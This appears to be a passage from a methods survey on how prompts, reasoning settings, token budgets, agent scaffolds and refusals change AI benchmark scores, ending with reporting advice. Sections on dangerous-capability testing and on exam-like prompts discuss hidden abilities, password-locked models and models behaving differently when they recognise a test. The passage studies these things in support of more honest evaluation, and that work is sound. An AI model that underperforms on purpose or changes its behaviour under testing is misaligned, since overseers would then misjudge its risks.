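A fixed prompt shows how models compare under one set of instructions. It is inexpensive and easy to reproduce, so it is useful for tracking successive models. But the prompt may suit some models better than others, especially if it was written for an older generation. In Khan's GSM8K experiment, GPT-5 scored 3 points higher than GPT-4o with a simple step-by-step prompt and 3 points lower with a restrictive one. GPT-4o answered only 100 of the problems, so the reversal is uncertain, but an evaluator who had used only one prompt would have had no reason to check for it. Running several fixed prompts and publishing the range of scores would reveal this kind of problem.

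Searching for the best prompt for each model measures how well each one can do when someone tries to get good results from it. The search has to include prompts that could help either kind of model. If every candidate prompt is a variant of "think step by step", the search will mostly help the non-reasoning models. A fairer set would also include a plain prompt and prompts with definitions, worked examples or different output formats.

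Evaluators also have to put equal effort into prompting each model, which is hard to arrange. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, points out that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning agent scaffolds for two of the models in its main paper on agent capabilities and did lighter work on the rest. Evaluators could set the same limits for every model on prompts, practice questions and hours of work.

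Picking the best prompt on the test questions inflates the score. Suppose eight prompts are equally good for a model, and switching between any two of them changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the highest of the eight scores will exceed the model's true accuracy on those prompts by about 2.3 points on average, by chance. With ReasonLab's 4,348 questions, the excess would be about half a point. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on a new model and two on its rival gives the new model an advantage of about two points on GPQA Diamond, even if no prompt is better than any other.

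The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score the model on another. This leaves fewer questions for scoring, which matters when the benchmark is small. Setting aside half of GPQA Diamond would widen the 95% interval for a score of 70% from about ±6 points to ±9. Evaluators can recover most of the lost precision by choosing a prompt on each half, scoring the model with it on the other half and averaging the two results.

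Testing models with the prompts they will receive in practice shows how well they will work for a particular group of users. If those users type bare questions, a bare prompt is fair, even though it puts non-reasoning models further behind. If the answers go into a program that needs valid JSON, counting invalid JSON as a failure is also fair. But the results may not apply to other users, and a low score doesn't show that a model can't do the task. A company that can rewrite its prompts shouldn't reject a model because it did badly with the old ones.

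### Reasoning settings and token budgets

Switching reasoning on can affect scores much more than prompt wording does. In ReasonLab, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, nearly three times the average gain from a chain-of-thought instruction in the non-reasoning models. This moved GPT-5.4 from below Llama 4 Maverick to the highest score of the 18 configurations that answered every question. But switching reasoning on added only 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4, so evaluators can't correct for a missing reasoning mode by adding a standard amount to the score.

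Raising the reasoning budget had a smaller effect. Preet and colleagues compared a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens with one of 8,192:

| Model | Gain from the larger budget (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.10 |

GPT-5.4 got almost all the benefit of reasoning from the smaller budget, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 improved only with the larger one. With the smaller budget, Claude used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as with reasoning off. An evaluator who tested only that budget would have concluded that reasoning didn't help Claude on these questions.

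The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average, which helps explain why raising the limit brought only small gains.

Agents, by contrast, can use extra tokens to try something, see what happens and correct their mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent models with a wide range of token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. About 8% of the tasks in one of its cybersecurity collections were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

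A low token limit particularly affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimates that one simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

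Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a low token limit can hide part of the difference between generations. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher token budget.

More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. This could also explain ReasonLab's results, since a multiple-choice question gives a model nothing to run and no feedback until it has answered.

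An equal token limit isn't necessarily fair to both kinds of model, because a reasoning model may use much of it on thinking, while a non-reasoning model uses more of it on actions. Testing both at several limits would show whether one scores lower because it can't do the task or because it ran out of tokens. It would also show which model does better for a given amount of computation, which may matter more to a user than the highest score either can reach.

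### How much agent scaffolds change the result

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified when it ran in a simple agent scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%. The leading scaffolds often allowed more computation and included prompts written for the benchmark, so the 29-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffold software alone.

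Later leaderboard data show gaps of a similar size. For models with results from at least two scaffolds, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median difference of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffold. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The teams behind the scaffolds also put in different amounts of effort and submitted their results at different times.

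*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate these influences. An agent's ability is the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and a term for their particular pairing. The log-odds of solving a task depend on that ability minus the task's difficulty.

Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's is hard because 93 of the 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appeared in only one scaffold. If a strong model always runs in the same scaffold, nobody can tell whether its high scores come from the model or the scaffold. Bulut therefore also analyzed a subset of 35 runs, in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models.

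| Results analyzed | Variance due to model | Due to scaffold | Due to pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The estimate of the scaffold's share from the overlapping runs is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Results were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and in a smaller experiment that ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explained nine times as much of the variation in success as the scaffold.

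The scaffold can account for a small share of the variance and still have a large effect on one model. By Bulut's estimates for the overlapping runs, if an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, switching to a scaffold that is a standard deviation better raises that chance to about 72%. Switching instead to a model that is a standard deviation better raises it to about 91%. The scaffold's share is small partly because the models differ so much in ability, and it would probably be larger if they were closer.

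Using one scaffold for every model can still favor some models over others. Among the overlapping runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold. GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. But when Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, the order changed in only 2 of 15 cases, both with small differences.

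The benchmark also affects how well rankings carry over from one scaffold to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scores the agreement between scaffolds at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds when evaluating the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when comparing finished products.

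### Which models gain from a better scaffold

Some results suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less as models become more capable. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench Verified. The advantage of OpenHands, one of the elaborate scaffolds, over the minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. But the decline wasn't smooth in every model family.

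Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at models over a wider range of ability in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. On SWE-bench Verified, they had a language model update the agent scaffold by turning lessons from earlier attempts into "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when needed. The table also shows how often each model loaded a skill on another benchmark, SkillsBench, and how often it followed those it loaded.

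| Model | SWE-bench score before | Gain (points) | Loaded a skill | Followed a loaded skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The weakest model had the most room to improve but gained little, because it rarely loaded the skills and usually failed to follow them. It also followed the instructions less closely as it worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

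Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little because they already solved many of the tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had 34 points left to gain and improved by only 2.4. On SkillsBench, the same model gained 15.1 points, the most of any model tested. So whether a model benefits depends on whether the new procedures contain something it lacks for that task. The gains are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues report the best result from three versions of the updates.

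Starace's experiment is further evidence that sensitivity to scaffolding does not decline steadily as models become more capable. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The other two added a separate planning step, and one of them also had a rater to review progress. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points on the harder tasks.

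That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent, which did worst with Opus on these tasks, had a different set of tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning. The gaps for GPT-5.5 were much smaller, at 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones.

Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on, but because of the cost did not specify a reasoning setting, which the testing software treats as off. The results might not apply to models that plan in a separate reasoning channel, where an explicit planning step could be redundant. Google lists no off setting for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the five models, so it may have reasoned anyway. If so, the experiment compared one reasoning model with four non-reasoning ones as though reasoning were off for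 all five.

More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose prompts are much longer than those of METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds. Neither product significantly increased the time horizon of its developer's model. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples when both ran Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% when both ran GPT-5.

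METR notes that people mostly use products like Codex interactively, while its tests involve no human. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. Preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so giving models the same scaffold may still favor one of them.

### When a low score is supposed to be reassuring

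A poor prompt makes a model look less capable than it is. This is more serious in a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than in an ordinary benchmark, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. The risk already applies to current models, since OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its safety policy.

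*SWE-Test* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of the tests and Qwen3.7-Max passed none when both ran in a neutral scaffold. In scaffolds from their own developers, they passed 16.7% and 13.3%. An evaluator who used only the neutral scaffold might have concluded that neither model had much ability in this area.

These percentages are based on few successes, one and zero in the neutral scaffold and ten and eight in the others. Judging from the counts and percentages, Kimi had about 27 attempts in the neutral scaffold but 60 in its developer's, so the two conditions may not have covered the same tasks. Still, even a few successes refute a claim that a model can't do something.

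Guidelines from METR (2024) set out a procedure for avoiding this mistake. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of development tasks, then measure it on separate test tasks. They read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have a simple, general fix. Examples are a refusal, a cut-off prompt or an answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should correct these even when they appear during the final test.
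- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as an error in difficult technical reasoning. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development tasks, but count any that remain in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that could cause problems elsewhere. An agent that checks every step carefully might run out of tokens, for example, but telling it to hurry could lead to mistakes. Evaluators can fix these on the development tasks or correct them in the test.

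METR says that an agent should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks. It also says that evaluators should use the best-performing version of the agent they have and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. By this standard, a missing chain-of-thought instruction is a problem to fix before testing a non-reasoning model. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

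It also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out that ability without the password, they might also miss abilities in the models they evaluate.

METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds used some of these checks. Its researcher read transcripts from tasks where the commercial products did unusually badly and found that the scoring had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million. The estimated time horizon barely changed, so an inadequate budget is unlikely to explain the result.

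AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly advises researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of development and record negative as well as positive results. It also recommends trying every prompting technique that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought. ReasonLab suggests that chain-of-thought prompting will often add little to a reasoning model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but wrongly assuming that it won't help is a much worse mistake than trying it unnecessarily.

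AISI also adapts elicitation to the people who might misuse a model. An attacker with little skill may rely on simple prompts, while a well-funded group could build its own scaffold and run many copies of the model. Safety tests can therefore both search for the best prompt and try the prompts people are expected to use, but only the search can support a claim that skilled attackers would fail.

### Refusals and scores from different sources

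Many models refuse dangerous requests, so a low score in a safety test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Developers handle this in different ways in their system cards, the safety reports published with new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't learned to refuse in the same way. That version was still far from able to run an online influence campaign on its own, while the finished model refused the task. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in the same kind of test.

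OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes in some of its tests. Its system card, quoted in the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the result as a conservative upper bound on performance. This is a cautious way to decide on safeguards but a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models each solve 40% of the tasks, and one refuses 5% while the other refuses 25%. Their upper bounds are 45% and 65%, although there is no evidence that the second model is more capable. *GPT-6 Astra* suggests that a few of the model's large apparent improvements may have come from this adjustment.

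Refusals complicate ordinary benchmarks as well. According to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the Claude Fable 5 system card, 20.9% of the model's attempts on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal, after which the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The resulting score is useful to customers of the combined product but doesn't measure either model alone.

According to the same analysis, Anthropic ran Fable 5 at maximum effort, averaged most scores over five trials, and took competitors' scores from those companies' publications. Tables compiled this way can mix results from different prompts, budgets and scaffolds. A difference of a few points between companies is then weak evidence about which model is better, because each of these choices can change a score by at least that much.

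### Prompts that sound like a test

Evaluation prompts often ask for careful steps and a strict format, while users tend to write more casually. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, examined this difference in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. They gave it the same tasks in prompts that resembled an exam and in prompts that resembled everyday use. On mathematics questions, with 50 runs per condition, the exam-like wording had these effects:

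| Measure | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | +363 characters | +296 characters |
| Accuracy | +2 points | +12 points |
| Replies with only the answer | −42 points | −40 points |

The accuracy gains are one and six more correct answers, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. Answer-only replies clearly became less common, but this doesn't show that the model recognized a test. It may have just followed instructions, since the exam-like prompt asked for the steps and the everyday prompt asked for only the answer. A program that accepts only a bare number would still score the replies to the two prompts very differently.

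Ahmed and colleagues found a similar split in code-repair tasks. At high reasoning effort, exam-like wording raised the share of replies in the required format by 26 points but didn't increase the share with the right kind of fix. In another experiment, they praised the model for either caution or confidence. At high effort, it answered 19 of 24 questions correctly when praised for caution and 16 when praised for confidence, a difference too small to establish an effect on accuracy.

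One recommendation is to test each item both with wording that sounds like a test and with wording that doesn't, and to report the difference in scores. To isolate the effect of sounding like a test, though, an evaluator would have to keep the request for steps and the answer format the same in both versions.

Wording can also affect alignment tests, which measure traits such as honesty or a tendency to flatter the user. In small trials, rewording a prompt without changing its basic request often altered these scores, but the direction varied between models and tests. Asking about a situation hypothetically, however, consistently made models more likely to flatter. Starace cites a much larger study in which Gringras (2026) found that agent scaffolds had little effect on safety scores when the evaluation format stayed the same. An evaluator who sees a model behave worse under a new prompt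 should therefore check whether harmless rewordings produce changes of the same size.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a comparison between the two kinds of model much more easily if the evaluator publishes the following:

- **The full prompt and the reason for choosing it.** Changing a shared prompt in ReasonLab moved the reasoning models' lead by up to six points.
- **The number of prompts tried on each model, and the questions used to choose among them.** Picking the best of eight equally good prompts on GPQA Diamond can add about two points by luck.
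- **The reasoning setting and the reasoning tokens actually used.** GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2% of ReasonLab's questions with no reasoning requested.
- **How the evaluator obtained direct answers, and how long they were.** Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought against requested answers and 16.0 against forced ones.
- **Scores at more than one token budget for agents.** AISI's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 with a larger budget.
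- **The agent scaffold, its version and its tools.** Qwen3.7-Max passed none of the vulnerability tests in one scaffold and 13.3% in another.
- **Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, unreadable replies and replies cut off by a limit.** In Fan's test, 49% of Claude Haiku 4.5's elaborate JSON replies reached the token limit, and raising the limit recovered most of the lost accuracy.
- **The uncertainty of the difference between models.** Repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold to SWE-bench Verified differed by a median of 5.4 points.
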